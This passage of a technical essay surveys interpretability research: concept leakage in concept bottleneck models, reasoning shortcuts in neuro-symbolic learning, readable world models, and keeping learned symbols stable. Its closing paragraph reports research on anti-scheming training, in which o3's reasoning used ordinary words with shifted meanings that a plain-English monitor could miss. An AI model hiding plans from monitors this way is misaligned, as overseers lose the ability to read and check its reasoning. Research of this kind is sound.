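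y(i) = Σₖ w(k) x(i + k),

where x is the input, y the output and w the filter's weights. For example, a filter that subtracts each number from the next turns 0 0 1 1 0 0 into 0 1 0 −1 0. If the input shifts one place to the right, to 0 0 0 1 1 0, the output shifts too, to 0 0 1 0 −1. The same is true for any weights, except at the edges. An ordinary layer could learn this symmetry, but a convolutional layer can't express anything else.

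The guarantee covers only the symmetry, not what a filter detects, so a designer who labels a filter "strawberry" still has to check that it detects strawberries. Most human concepts are also much harder to express as a restriction on the weights than a shift in position is.

### Concept values that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of named concepts from its input, then predicts a label from those concepts alone. Designers often train both stages together by minimising

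λ · (error on the concepts) + (error on the label),

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. A person can then read the concepts and correct any that are wrong.

Suppose a model has to decide whether a strawberry is edible, and its only named concept is "red". Strawberries are red or green and real or wax, with all four combinations equally common, and only the red, real ones are edible. Using colour alone, the model can be right at most 75% of the time. But it can reach 100% if its value for "red" is 0.99 for a red real strawberry, 0.90 for a red wax one, and 0.01 for a green one. Rounded to 0 or 1, these values always give the correct colour. If a person changes the 0.90 to 1 because the wax strawberry is definitely red, the model will classify it as edible.

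This is concept leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as accuracy beyond what the best predictor could achieve from the true concepts, which is 25 percentage points here. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, instead compare how much information the predicted concept ĉ and the true concept c contain about the label y:

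CTL = max(0, I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y)).

In the strawberry example, this concepts-task leakage is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. A second score measures the extra information that concepts carry about each other.

Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatments using concepts from a local biopsy. If the right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, training can hide information about the spread in a concept such as tumour grade. When a doctor corrects the grade, the recommendation may then change for reasons unrelated to the grade. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which the concept "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict the label "male".

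Ordinary accuracy scores can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy on a tabular dataset and two image datasets of simple shapes. They replaced every predicted concept with its true value and compared the resulting accuracy with that of a final stage trained on true concepts from the start. The last column shows the difference in percentage points.

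| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | Concepts as probabilities | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 |
| Table of numbers | Concepts as unbounded scores | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 |
| dSprites | Higher λ | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 |
| dSprites | Lower λ | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 |
| 3dshapes | Higher λ | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3dshapes | Lower λ | 100% | 100% | 67.4 |

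Both models looked perfect on the 3dshapes images, but one made very poor predictions when given the true concepts. Its accuracy alone would have given no reason to distrust the labels.

Leakage increased when training gave the concepts little weight or when their values could express more than the human labels, such as an unbounded score for a yes-or-no concept. It also tended to increase when the concepts weren't sufficient to predict the label, or when the final stage was too simple to compute the label from them. Raising λ reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it.

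More recent tests still find leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model (which represents each concept as a list of numbers), and 0.108 for a model with probabilistic concepts. A fourth design scored 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model uses its concepts. These figures come from one training run per design.

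*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether a model still predicts well after its concepts are shuffled. If the predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% on a set of images with ten classes. One model, which scores images against concept names instead of using human concept labels, leaked strongly because its final stage could use class information in the continuous scores. The paper's own design, which models how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage. *CBM-Bench* (2026) includes CTL among its standard measures, which may make later designs easier to compare.

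### Correct answers from the wrong symbols

Even a model whose concepts carry no extra information may assign them the wrong meanings. In many neuro-symbolic models, a neural network turns the input into symbols, and fixed rules compute the answer from them. People often train these models on the answers alone. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews "reasoning shortcuts", in which the rules give correct answers even though the network has assigned the symbols incorrectly.

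Suppose a network reads handwritten digits one at a time, and a fixed rule adds them. The training data contain two sums:

4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5.

The network could read every digit correctly, but it could also read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Two digits can add up to 9 in ten ways and to 5 in six ways, so 60 assignments fit the data and 59 of them are wrong. A network that learned this shortcut would compute 4 + 2 as 3 + 4 and get 7 instead of 6.

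More examples can solve the problem. If the data also include 5 + 5 = 10, the network must read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. Adding the example 5 + 3 = 8 then determines the other two digits.

Even with complete data, though, a model can learn a shortcut. In a simplified driving task, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model that confuses the two always makes the right decision, so no set of driving decisions can reveal the mistake. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing its concepts in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

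The same thing can happen when an agent learns by trial and error. In one game, the agent has to collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. Swapping the two symbols does no harm in this task, but it would cause trouble in a new task that required only the gem.

### Remedies and their costs

Making the model less expressive removes some unintended solutions. For a concept bottleneck, the strictest option is to train the two stages separately and pass only yes-or-no values between them. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores near zero for such models, as expected from the design. However, accuracy falls when the named concepts are incomplete. When they removed a large share of the concepts from a bird-identification dataset, the final stage's best possible accuracy, given the true values of the remaining concepts, fell from 100% to about 84%. *Foundations of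 Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that extra information about the label could be useful in such cases if designers control it well, but argues that leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

Restrictions can also reduce reasoning shortcuts. In the stairway example, the lamp is on exactly when its two switches are in different positions. Suppose a network learns to read the switches from photographs, with training data that record only whether the lamp is on. If the network can map each combination of positions to any combination, 16 assignments fit the data and 15 of them are wrong. If it has to read each switch separately, the only wrong assignment left is the one that swaps up and down for both switches. But a designer can impose this restriction only if the switches are easy to separate in the image. Street scenes need an extra system to find the objects, and its errors can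 enter the training data.

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. This takes a lot of work, because a flexible network could learn the labelled combinations correctly and still get others wrong. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination, which means 1,024 for ten yes-or-no concepts. Labels from a large pretrained model take less human effort but contain errors.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a method that needs fewer labels because it compares each input with a few labelled examples of each concept. It works best if examples of the same concept form clear clusters inside the network. Marconato and colleagues report that both full labelling and this method prevented all shortcuts in several arithmetic and logic tasks. None of the four remedies tested on the driving task, including these two, prevented all shortcuts there.

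A designer can also train a model to respond properly to interventions. During training, the concept embedding model sometimes receives the true value of a concept in place of its own prediction, so that it learns to benefit from corrections. The model has one list of numbers for when a concept is true and another for when it is false. Parisini and colleagues found that, on two of their five datasets, this training made the list that matched the true value more informative about the label. A correction could therefore improve the answer by selecting a list with extra information, rather than because the model used the concept as intended. Good performance after corrections is thus weak evidence that the concepts carry only the information they should. Such models also kept essentially the same accuracy on the bird dataset with only a tenth of the named concepts, which suggests that most of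 the useful information didn't depend on the names.

Training on several tasks that use the same symbols can rule out assignments that work for only one of the tasks. The table shows how many assignments still fit the two digit sums when the training data include more than those sums.

| Extra information | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| The model must redraw each digit from its symbol | 36 |
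| Which digit in each pair is larger | 15 |
| A direct label for the digit 5 | 6 |
| The product of each pair | 4 |
| The products and which digit is larger | 1 |
| Direct labels for the digits 5 and 3 | 1 |

Redrawing prevents two different digits from sharing a symbol, but they can still swap symbols. Swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, gives the same sums and products because neither operation depends on the order of the digits. Marconato and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to state that sums and products together leave only the correct assignment. A comparison task removes these swaps. Each additional task needs its own labels, and designers have no general method for finding a set of tasks that removes every shortcut.

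### World models with physical meanings

Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, try to give latent variables fixed physical meanings. In their definition, a function v must translate the latent state z into the physical quantities that describe the environment, and it must satisfy

v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z)).

Here dyn is the learned rule of change and dyn_phys is the true physical rule. Predicting and then translating must give the same result as translating and then applying the physics. The definition doesn't require v to be simple, so even the computer inside the simulator could satisfy it.

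Their four principles are more practical. A model should have separate branches for different jobs, such as tracking a car's own motion and tracking its position relative to other cars. Its variables should change in the right way when the input changes, so that shifting an object in the image shifts its position variable but changing the brightness doesn't. Training should use any available labels, including rough ones. Separate decoders should draw different parts of the image, which makes each decoder smaller and easier to verify.

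Peper and colleagues tested these ideas on Cart Pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land. Four numbers describe Cart Pole and eight describe Lunar Lander. The models had 64 latent variables, and the baseline learned physical meanings for only the first few.

Separate branches reduced the error in predicting the physical state, especially further into the future. Training the variables to respond correctly to shifts helped at every prediction horizon in Lunar Lander but had less effect in Cart Pole. Estimating velocity from successive positions also helped when position and angle had labels but velocity did not.

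The results for separate decoders were less encouraging:

| Environment | Decoder | Parameters | Image error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Single | 200,259 | 0.029 |
| Cart Pole | Three parts | 144,665 | 0.052 |
| Lunar Lander | Single | 360,773 | 0.188 |
| Lunar Lander | Three parts | 78,101 | 0.306 |

Peper and colleagues call the image quality comparable, but the error rose by 81% in Cart Pole and 63% in Lunar Lander. The inputs also differed, because the separate decoders received the exact physical state and the single decoder received learned latent variables. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the decoder.

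For the first three principles, they measured how well the models predicted physical quantities. These measurements show that the named variables contained useful information, but not that they contained nothing else or that the other variables didn't duplicate it. Parisini and colleagues' tests would be a useful addition. Someone could replace the position variable with its true value and check whether the predicted future changes according to the laws of physics. The second principle only adds a training penalty for violations, so it doesn't rule them out as a convolutional network does.

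*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) puts a concept bottleneck inside a Dreamer-type world model. The model represents each of its k named concepts with m numbers and uses another m numbers for everything those concepts don't cover. All m(k + 1) numbers go to the parts of the model that predict the future and choose actions. Training combines Dreamer's usual objective with a penalty for errors on the concepts and another that pushes the named and unnamed parts toward being at right angles to each other.

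The extra channel is sensible because no list of concepts will cover a whole environment. But keeping the unnamed part at right angles to the named part doesn't prevent it from carrying its own copy of a named concept. For example, the vectors (c, 0) and (0, c) are at right angles for every value of c, and c can be read from either one. The rest of the model could then use the unnamed copy. The named part uses the same kind of concept embedding that Parisini and colleagues found to leak, so this design needs a leakage test before anyone relies on its labels.

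A text bottleneck might have a similar weakness. The training method in *Textual Belief States for World Models* forces predictive information through a written description, but the model could in principle use the choice between two synonyms to convey something that neither word means.

### Concepts shared by many hypotheses

Another proposal is to leave the model as expressive as it needs to be and look for human concepts afterwards, in the information that many likely hypotheses share. People's concept of a strawberry still works after they learn quantum field theory. If a learner considers many programs that fit its observations, most of them should therefore contain the concept in some form. Details found in only one program are less likely to matter to people or to survive further learning.

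For example, given the two models of the block robot, the search would keep the arrangement of the blocks, which both models contain, and discard "block A", which only one contains. This test is like the redundancy condition for natural latents, but it compares hypotheses instead of parts of the data.

The simulated computer would be less of a problem for this method, because a designer wouldn't have to assume that simulated carbon stands for real carbon. But the method needs a way to find the same information in programs with completely different structures. It also needs to exclude trivial answers, such as the raw pixels of past observations, which count as shared information because every successful program can reproduce them. The mediation condition might help, since it requires the shared information to explain how different parts of the data are related.

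The proposal may also yield concepts that are too coarse. If only half the likely hypotheses distinguish real strawberries from wax ones, the shared concept might cover both. The proposal is still a research direction, not an algorithm. Nobody has shown that the shared information would match human concepts closely enough to specify a goal.

### When a specified meaning holds

For neuro-symbolic models with fixed rules, Marconato and colleagues give conditions under which training must find the intended concepts. The true concepts must be recognisable from the input and sufficient to determine the label. No unintended assignment may fit the training data. The number of unintended assignments is

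#{α : K(α(g)) = K(g) for every g in the training data} − 1.

Here g is a true combination of concepts, α is any assignment the network can learn, and K(g) is the label the rules give. The 1 removes the correct assignment from the count. The rules must also not produce more confident label predictions when the network splits its probability between combinations that lead to different labels. If the count is zero and the other conditions hold, a model that fits the labels perfectly on unlimited data has the correct concepts.

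The strawberry classifier fails because colour isn't enough to determine whether a strawberry is edible. The digit reader fails because 59 wrong assignments fit its two sums. If its training data covered every pair of digits, no wrong assignment would fit. For example, 0 + 0 = 0 would force it to read 0 correctly, and 1 + 1 = 2 would do the same for 1.

The number of shortcuts can be huge even for simple rules. Suppose a car uses three yes-or-no concepts, for a green light, a red light and a pedestrian, and may go only when there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. One combination means "go" and the other seven mean "stop". A network that can mistake any of those seven for any other has 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts, one for each incorrect way of mapping the seven combinations to each other.

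Designers can estimate the number of shortcuts before training, but computing it exactly is hard. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking that no two concepts can be swapped isn't enough, because a longer cycle may still be a shortcut, with A read as B, B as C and C as A.

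Another check is to train several models and compare their concepts. If they all predict the labels perfectly but disagree about the concepts, at least one has learned a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten models are enough for useful warnings. If the models agree, they may still all have learned the same shortcut.

World models usually have to learn their rules as well as their concepts, which allows many more mistakes. Suppose a model must output 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 if it is even. Its training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. If it correctly maps even digits to 0 and odd digits to 1 but learns to subtract the second value from the first, it gets every training pair right. On an even digit followed by an odd one, it outputs −1. Direct labels for "even" and "odd" wouldn't prevent this, because the concepts are already correct. The training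 data would also have to include the missing combination, or the designer would have to specify the rule in advance. Even if the model learns the correct concepts and rules, further training can change both.

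## Keeping a growing vocabulary readable

Later training can change even a correctly learned vocabulary, so a designer might let the model invent whatever concepts it needs and only ensure that people can trace the new ones back to words they know. Ruthenis proposed a way to do this in *Research Agenda* (September 2025), the first post in the series on standalone world models. The plan is to compress a large, varied dataset as far as possible, while measuring the length of the result in a language people can read, such as Python.

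### A chain of definitions

Python may be a poor language for describing the universe briefly. A good compressor would then spend some bits defining a better language and write the rest of the world model in that one, which might look as alien as a network's internal activity. Ruthenis argues that people could learn it anyway. Laid out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. The world has a layered structure, in which each layer is simple to describe given the layers before it.
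2. A description that follows these layers is also the shortest complete description of the data, because it states each shared fact only once.
3. A powerful enough compressor will find that description, or something close to it.
4. If length counts in Python, the compressor must define any new language in Python and pay for every bit of the definition.
5. The cheapest definition is a chain of simple steps. An opaque neural network would cost too much, because the definition would have to specify every parameter separately.
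6. People can understand a step that is simple given the steps before it.

A reader could therefore pick any concept, trace its definition back to plain Python, then work forwards again, learning each new term on the way. Ruthenis compares this to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, which is a lot of work but much less than discovering the physics.

As with the library for delayed processes, a definition shortens the model overall only if enough rules use it. The compressor would therefore leave out a name that only one rule uses, even if the name would help a human reader.

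The main evidence for premise 1 is that people manage. They understand a body through its organs and an economy through its firms, and they rarely need to hold much in mind at once. One critic replied that most human expertise isn't readable even to its owner: native speakers can't state the grammar they use, and researchers can't explain their taste in problems. Ruthenis answered that "cat", "tree" and "grammar" are still concepts people can retrieve and reason with, and that a superhuman model readable to that degree would teach us a great deal. The critic agreed, but guessed, with huge uncertainty, that a model this readable made from GPT-10 would be about as useful as an ordinary GPT-6. (Neither existed at the time.)

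### What a bound on length leaves out

Ruthenis also argues that making a world model readable should add only a fixed amount to its length, however large the model grows. The argument relies on the earlier theorem that switching programming languages adds at most the length of an interpreter, since any general language can interpret any other.

Suppose an interpreter for the alien language takes 10,000 bits in Python, and the world model takes a million bits in the alien language. The theorem guarantees that a short Python version of the model exists, but that version could be a file with the interpreter at the top and the million bits pasted underneath. Only the interpreter, the first 1% of the file, would be readable.

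The theorem doesn't limit running time either. An interpreter can be short but very slow, so a translation that adds a fixed number of bits may multiply the computation. Ruthenis describes the added computation as constant, which the theorem doesn't establish.

The Game of Life shows a deeper reason why time matters. Suppose someone records 1,000 frames of a grid of 100 by 100 cells, or 10 million bits. With unlimited computing power, the shortest description is probably the starting grid, the rule and the number of frames, which takes little more than 10,000 bits. Adding a definition of "glider" would only make it longer, since the rule already reproduces every frame. So premise 2 fails here, because the shortest description leaves out the concept a person would want.

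Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same observation about Life: such concepts help only an observer who can't afford to simulate every cell. They therefore look for the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

among programs that finish within a time limit T. Here |P| is the program's length, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data X with its help. They call the length of the winning program the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure an observer with that much time can extract.

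In one experiment, researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple rule. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, because the outcome looks random to a learner without enough compute to work it out. Under rule 54, they kept improving and learned much more structure. All three rules are equally short, so a rule's length is a poor guide to how large a vocabulary a learner with limited time will need.

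Ruthenis could adopt a time limit, which would bring "glider" back into the model. But the limit would reward any structure that saves time, whether or not people can read it.

### Describing a network without listing its weights

Premise 5 rules out neural networks because every parameter adds to the number of bits needed. This is right if the definition lists the weights. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits, far more than the labels of a typical image dataset.

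There is a much cheaper way. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, imagine a sender who has images with labels and a receiver who has only the images. Both start with the same untrained network, the same training program and the same random seed. The sender transmits the first few labels with no help from the network, at log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits each if there are ten classes. Both sides train on those labels and use the resulting network to encode the next batch. A label to which the network gives 90% probability costs only 0.15 bits. They retrain on everything so far and continue, so the total is

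L = t₁ log₂ K + Σₛ −log₂ p(labels of batch s | network trained on all earlier batches),

where K is the number of classes and t₁ the size of the first batch. At the end the receiver can train on the full set and own the finished network, although the sender never transmitted a single weight.

The table compares this method with others on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The figures are in thousands of bits, and those for methods that send weights exclude the bits needed to encode the labels.

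| What the sender transmits | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, with no model | 199 | 166 |
| Every weight as a 32-bit number | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Weights after specialised compression | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Labels only, with retraining at each stage | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The networks in the bottom row were also accurate, at 99.5% and 93.3% on new images. A compressor that measures description length in bits of Python would therefore tend to choose a program like "build this network, start from seed 0, train it on the data so far". The program is short and each line is easy to read. But the concepts are in the trained weights, which the program defines only as "whatever training produces". Similarly, a chain of definitions could include the step "concept 4,182 is the output of unit 4,182", which is very simple given the step before it but doesn't explain what the concept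 means.

Blier and Ollivier took the difference between the total L and the cost of the same labels under the finished network as a measure of the information in the weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, made this precise. If training is deterministic, they prove that on average

L − L̂ ≥ H(θ | X),

where L̂ is the cost of the labels under the finished network, and H(θ | X) is the number of bits needed to identify the weights θ for someone who knows the images X and how training works. This applies only if the network gives the true labels at least as much probability as someone could infer from the images and the final weights alone. The condition fails for networks that fit badly, and for networks whose weights practically spell out the labels.

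Yang and colleagues can't check the condition directly, so they tested whether the difference L − L̂ behaves like a measure of complexity. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, it had a correlation of 0.92 with how much worse each network did on new images than on its training images. In a second test, three of 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100 had a negative difference, which can't be an upper limit on any length, and all three had barely learned their training data. These results are reasonably good support for the measure, but a correlation with performance doesn't prove the condition holds. The direction of the inequality is useful for premise 5 because it means that weights that take millions of bits to list may take only thousands to identify.

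Finzi and colleagues describe a code that sends the network alone, rather than producing it as a by-product of sending the labels. In this code, a student network trains on artificial examples drawn from a teacher network, and sending each example takes roughly as many bits as the two networks' predictions differ by. They also point to AlphaZero, whose learning algorithm is short to describe but whose strategy fills megabytes of weights.

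*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects the smallest weights that can produce an output with the length of the shortest program for it. It also shows how to store any string of bits in a block of a network's weights, with a small circuit to read it out. If short programs and networks with small weights are that closely related, brevity is a poor test for telling a readable model from an opaque one.

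### What a defender can reply

Ruthenis could say that a readable program would be even shorter, so the compressor would select it over a training loop. On CIFAR-10, that program would have to fit all its definitions, and the corrections for all its mistakes, into 45,300 bits. That is about 5,700 characters of text, or 140 lines of 40 characters, which seems like very little space for telling cats from dogs in photographs. A model of the whole world would have more room, because many tasks would share each definition. Nobody has built the compressor needed to test whether that is enough.

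A stronger reply is to change the score so that it counts the length of the finished model instead of the program that generates it. Trained weights would then have to appear in full, and premise 5 would hold again. But the score would no longer be plain description length, so the argument in premise 2 would need a new proof. The designer would also have to say which computed results count as part of the model, to distinguish a million trained weights from harmless results such as a multiplication table filled in by a loop.

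A time limit on each prediction would have a similar effect. Finzi and colleagues use the usual estimate that training a network of N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and evaluating one token takes about 2N. With 50,000 training tokens, retraining from scratch would take 150,000 times as long as one prediction. A strict limit would prevent this retraining, but it would also exclude a readable model that has to reason for a while.

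Programs that contain no network can also be hard to read. One commenter on *Research Agenda* noted that Python may be more readable than C, yet some Python programs are very hard to understand, and not only because they are long. Shorter programs can be even harder to read. Demski's bird diary, which a computer can compress into a jumble, is a small example. Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) argues that a perfectly compressed object looks like noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. Ruthenis expects some of this "code golf" (programmers' term for writing the shortest possible program for sport) and thinks practical adjustments can deal with it. Ruthenis conceded to the commenter that part of the hope is that the universe is understandable, so that the hard-to-read programs never come up.

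The argument depends mostly on that hope. It may be justified for physics, where short laws have turned out to be teachable, though students need years to learn them. I wouldn't expect it to be justified for strawberries or traffic.

 The examples that support the argument come mostly from science, where people have already kept what they could explain to one another.

Another commenter cited Shane Legg's theorem that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about as complex as those sequences. Ruthenis replied that a complex predictor can still be well organised. Wikipedia is far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but readers can find the article they want and ignore the rest. The reply is fair, since Legg's theorem concerns total length and not organisation. But readability then has to come from the organisation, which a score based only on length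 doesn't measure.

Existing systems that write world models as code give limited encouragement. Khan and colleagues chose code partly so that people could interpret, edit and verify the result. *PoE-World* (2025) reports that world models written as code need less data than neural networks, but that earlier ones struggled beyond simple grid worlds because they searched for one large program to explain everything. It combines many small programs instead. This fits Ruthenis's picture of locally simple parts, but a language model trained on human code writes the parts in these systems, so their readability doesn't come from compression.

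### Five million lines of code

A separate forum debate was about whether a learned model made of code would be any easier to read than a network. It began with a researcher who wanted to understand intelligence well enough to write a world-modelling algorithm by hand. The researcher gave the example of a small network that had learned to do modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms. The obvious Python version is far easier to follow.

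A critic replied that modular arithmetic is a misleading example because the Python version has no unlabelled parameters. The critic said a realistic comparison would be between an image classifier with 100 million weights and one with 5 million lines of Python and a million nonsense variable names. The critic granted that the code would be slightly less inscrutable.

The researcher answered that code is easier to prove things about because its structure is discrete. Software could also rewrite the code step by step, without changing what it does, to look for a form that people understand better. Someone who understands the program that builds the world model could also restrict what it builds, much as programmers avoid the "goto" command because it makes code hard to follow. The critic doubted that proofs about code would cover what a machine does in the real world, and thought that rewritten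 code would be less inscrutable but still inscrutable. The critic also pointed out that the learning algorithms behind today's networks are already short and legible, even though what they learn is not.

Both have a point, and they are partly talking about different things. Code allows operations that weights don't, such as searching for every use of a variable. These show how `v48213` relates to `v901`, but not what either stands for. Large readable models do exist. Another forum user listed a game engine, Pixar's rendering software and an epidemic simulator, but people wrote all of these, with names and comments to help other people read them. A score that penalizes every character discourages descriptive names and comments. If each character adds 8 bits, calling a predicate `c` instead of `clear` saves 32 bits every time it appears. Leaving names out of the score would remove that penalty,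 but the score still wouldn't favor good names. A language model could add names afterwards, but someone would have to check them against the data, as Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues had to do with their robot's predicates.

### Preserving a symbol during further learning

Suppose a robot has a readable symbol, "clear", and has to keep learning. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (2020) treats this kind of learning as the sender-and-receiver game above, in which the model predicts each observation from the earlier ones and is penalized for poor predictions. The meaning of "clear" can therefore drift without added penalty as long as the model's predictions don't get worse.

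 The designer has to add the protection separately, and there are several ways to do it.

The simplest method is to freeze the grounding, so that the classifier for "clear" never changes. This works if the classifier reads camera images directly. If it reads the activity of a network that is still learning, the designer has to freeze the layers beneath it too, because a fixed classifier gives wrong answers once the directions it reads in that activity have changed. Freezing also preserves mistakes. A robot whose "strawberry" classifier was frozen before it encountered wax fruit would keep classifying wax strawberries as real ones.

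A gentler method penalises change. In elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), the network minimises

(error on the new task) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there is one weight with F = 1, its old value is 0, and the error on the new task is (θ − 1)². Training then settles at θ = 2/(2 + λ). With no penalty the weight moves all the way to 1. With λ = 2 it stops at 0.5 and leaves an error of 0.25, and with λ = 18 it barely moves, to 0.1, and leaves an error of 0.81. The designer can choose any point on this curve but can't have both a fixed weight and a perfect fit to the new task.

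A small change in weights can shift a symbol's meaning more than a large one does, so it may be better to penalise changes in the symbol's output. The robot would keep a set of old images and be penalised whenever its new reading of "clear" on them differed from the old one. This protects the meaning only on images similar to the stored ones.

A designer can also store how a symbol should relate to concepts that don't exist yet. In the discussion of Ruthenis's agenda, one commenter observed that part of a concept's meaning lies in its connections to others, so a stable concept should carry those connections with it. Ruthenis suggested something like a system of types, in which a new object inherits properties such as having a taste once the model recognises it as a fruit. For "clear", the designer might store the rule that anything resting on a block makes it unclear. This rule covers a cloth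 lying on the block, even if the robot has never encountered cloth before, but it doesn't settle whether a magnet hovering above the block makes it unclear.

A model can keep old definitions alongside new ones instead of choosing between them. It stores `clear_1` and `clear_2`, evaluates both, and reports every case where they differ. Old rules and goals continue to use the version they were written for until a person approves the switch. However, the number of classifiers keeps growing, and the old ones still need inputs in a compatible format.

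Whatever the method, someone has to retest the symbol. Old cases show whether the model has forgotten something, but not whether the symbol applies correctly to wax fruit or hovering magnets, so each retest also needs new cases with fresh labels. If a symbol makes no mistakes in 300 independent cases, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, which is how often a poisonous strawberry might turn up, takes about 30,000 cases without a mistake.

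### Forgetting, drift and the price of stability

In continual learning, where a network learns one task after another, how much the network appears to forget depends on how forgetting is measured. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, compared a network's remaining accuracy on an old task with the accuracy of a fresh linear probe trained on its current activity. The fresh probe often recovered much of what the network seemed to have forgotten, which means the information had survived but the old readout no longer fitted it. A label that a person attached to the old readout can therefore stop being reliable even though the information is still there.

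Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that the later layers of image classifiers change most when the classifiers are trained on a new task, and that freezing the early layers did little harm to learning it. Freezing simple visual features therefore hinders new learning less than freezing the abstract concepts people usually want to label.

Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) studied named concepts directly in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*. Their models extracted symbols from images and applied fixed rules, as in the digit sums, but learned the tasks one after another. Methods that protected only the final answers could carry a reasoning shortcut from an early task into later ones. Their own method preserved the concepts better by giving the model a few concept labels and having it rehearse its earlier concept predictions on stored examples.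 This stability is a risk if the model first learns the wrong meaning for a concept, because rehearsal preserves that meaning too.

This tension has no general solution. A fixed vocabulary will miss distinctions such as real and wax, but if the vocabulary changes freely, its labels will stop matching what the symbols mean. It makes sense to protect the few symbols that goals and safety checks depend on, and let the rest change.

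### Teaching people the model's concepts

People can also learn the new vocabulary. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, published in PNAS. They searched for directions in AlphaZero's activity that distinguished the line of play it chose from worse alternatives. They kept a direction only if it was teachable, meaning that another network improved at choosing moves after training on positions that illustrated it. They also checked for novelty by testing whether AlphaZero's games explained the direction better than human games did.

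Four grandmasters then solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves for those positions, and solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. Four players are too few for a reliable estimate of the effect, and some of the gain may reflect a better feel for AlphaZero's style in general. The study shows that even some of the best players in the world can learn something from a machine's concept. But they learned from examples, without a definition, so it doesn't show that their version of the concept matches AlphaZero's.

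Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models need new words for such concepts. Their method adds one invented word to a language model and trains only the numbers that represent that word, using examples of the behaviour it should stand for. Because the other weights stay frozen, prompts without the new word work exactly as before. One new word controlled the length of answers, and another made them more varied.

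A follow-up with Oyvind Tafjord, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), asked models to explain their new words in English. The researchers tested an explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations passed, but the researchers also found what they call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that had a similar effect on the model although people see no connection, so an explanation can work for the model and still mislead a human reader.

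Models may also change the meanings of existing words without being asked to. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, regardless of what the words in its written reasoning mean. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, reported that the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 contained words such as "disclaim", "vantage", "overshadow" and "watchers" in places where their usual meanings made little sense. Some of these uses may follow a private convention and others may be meaningless habit, and it is hard to tell which from the text. A monitor that looks for suspicious plans in plain English could miss a plan written in ordinary words whose meanings have changed.
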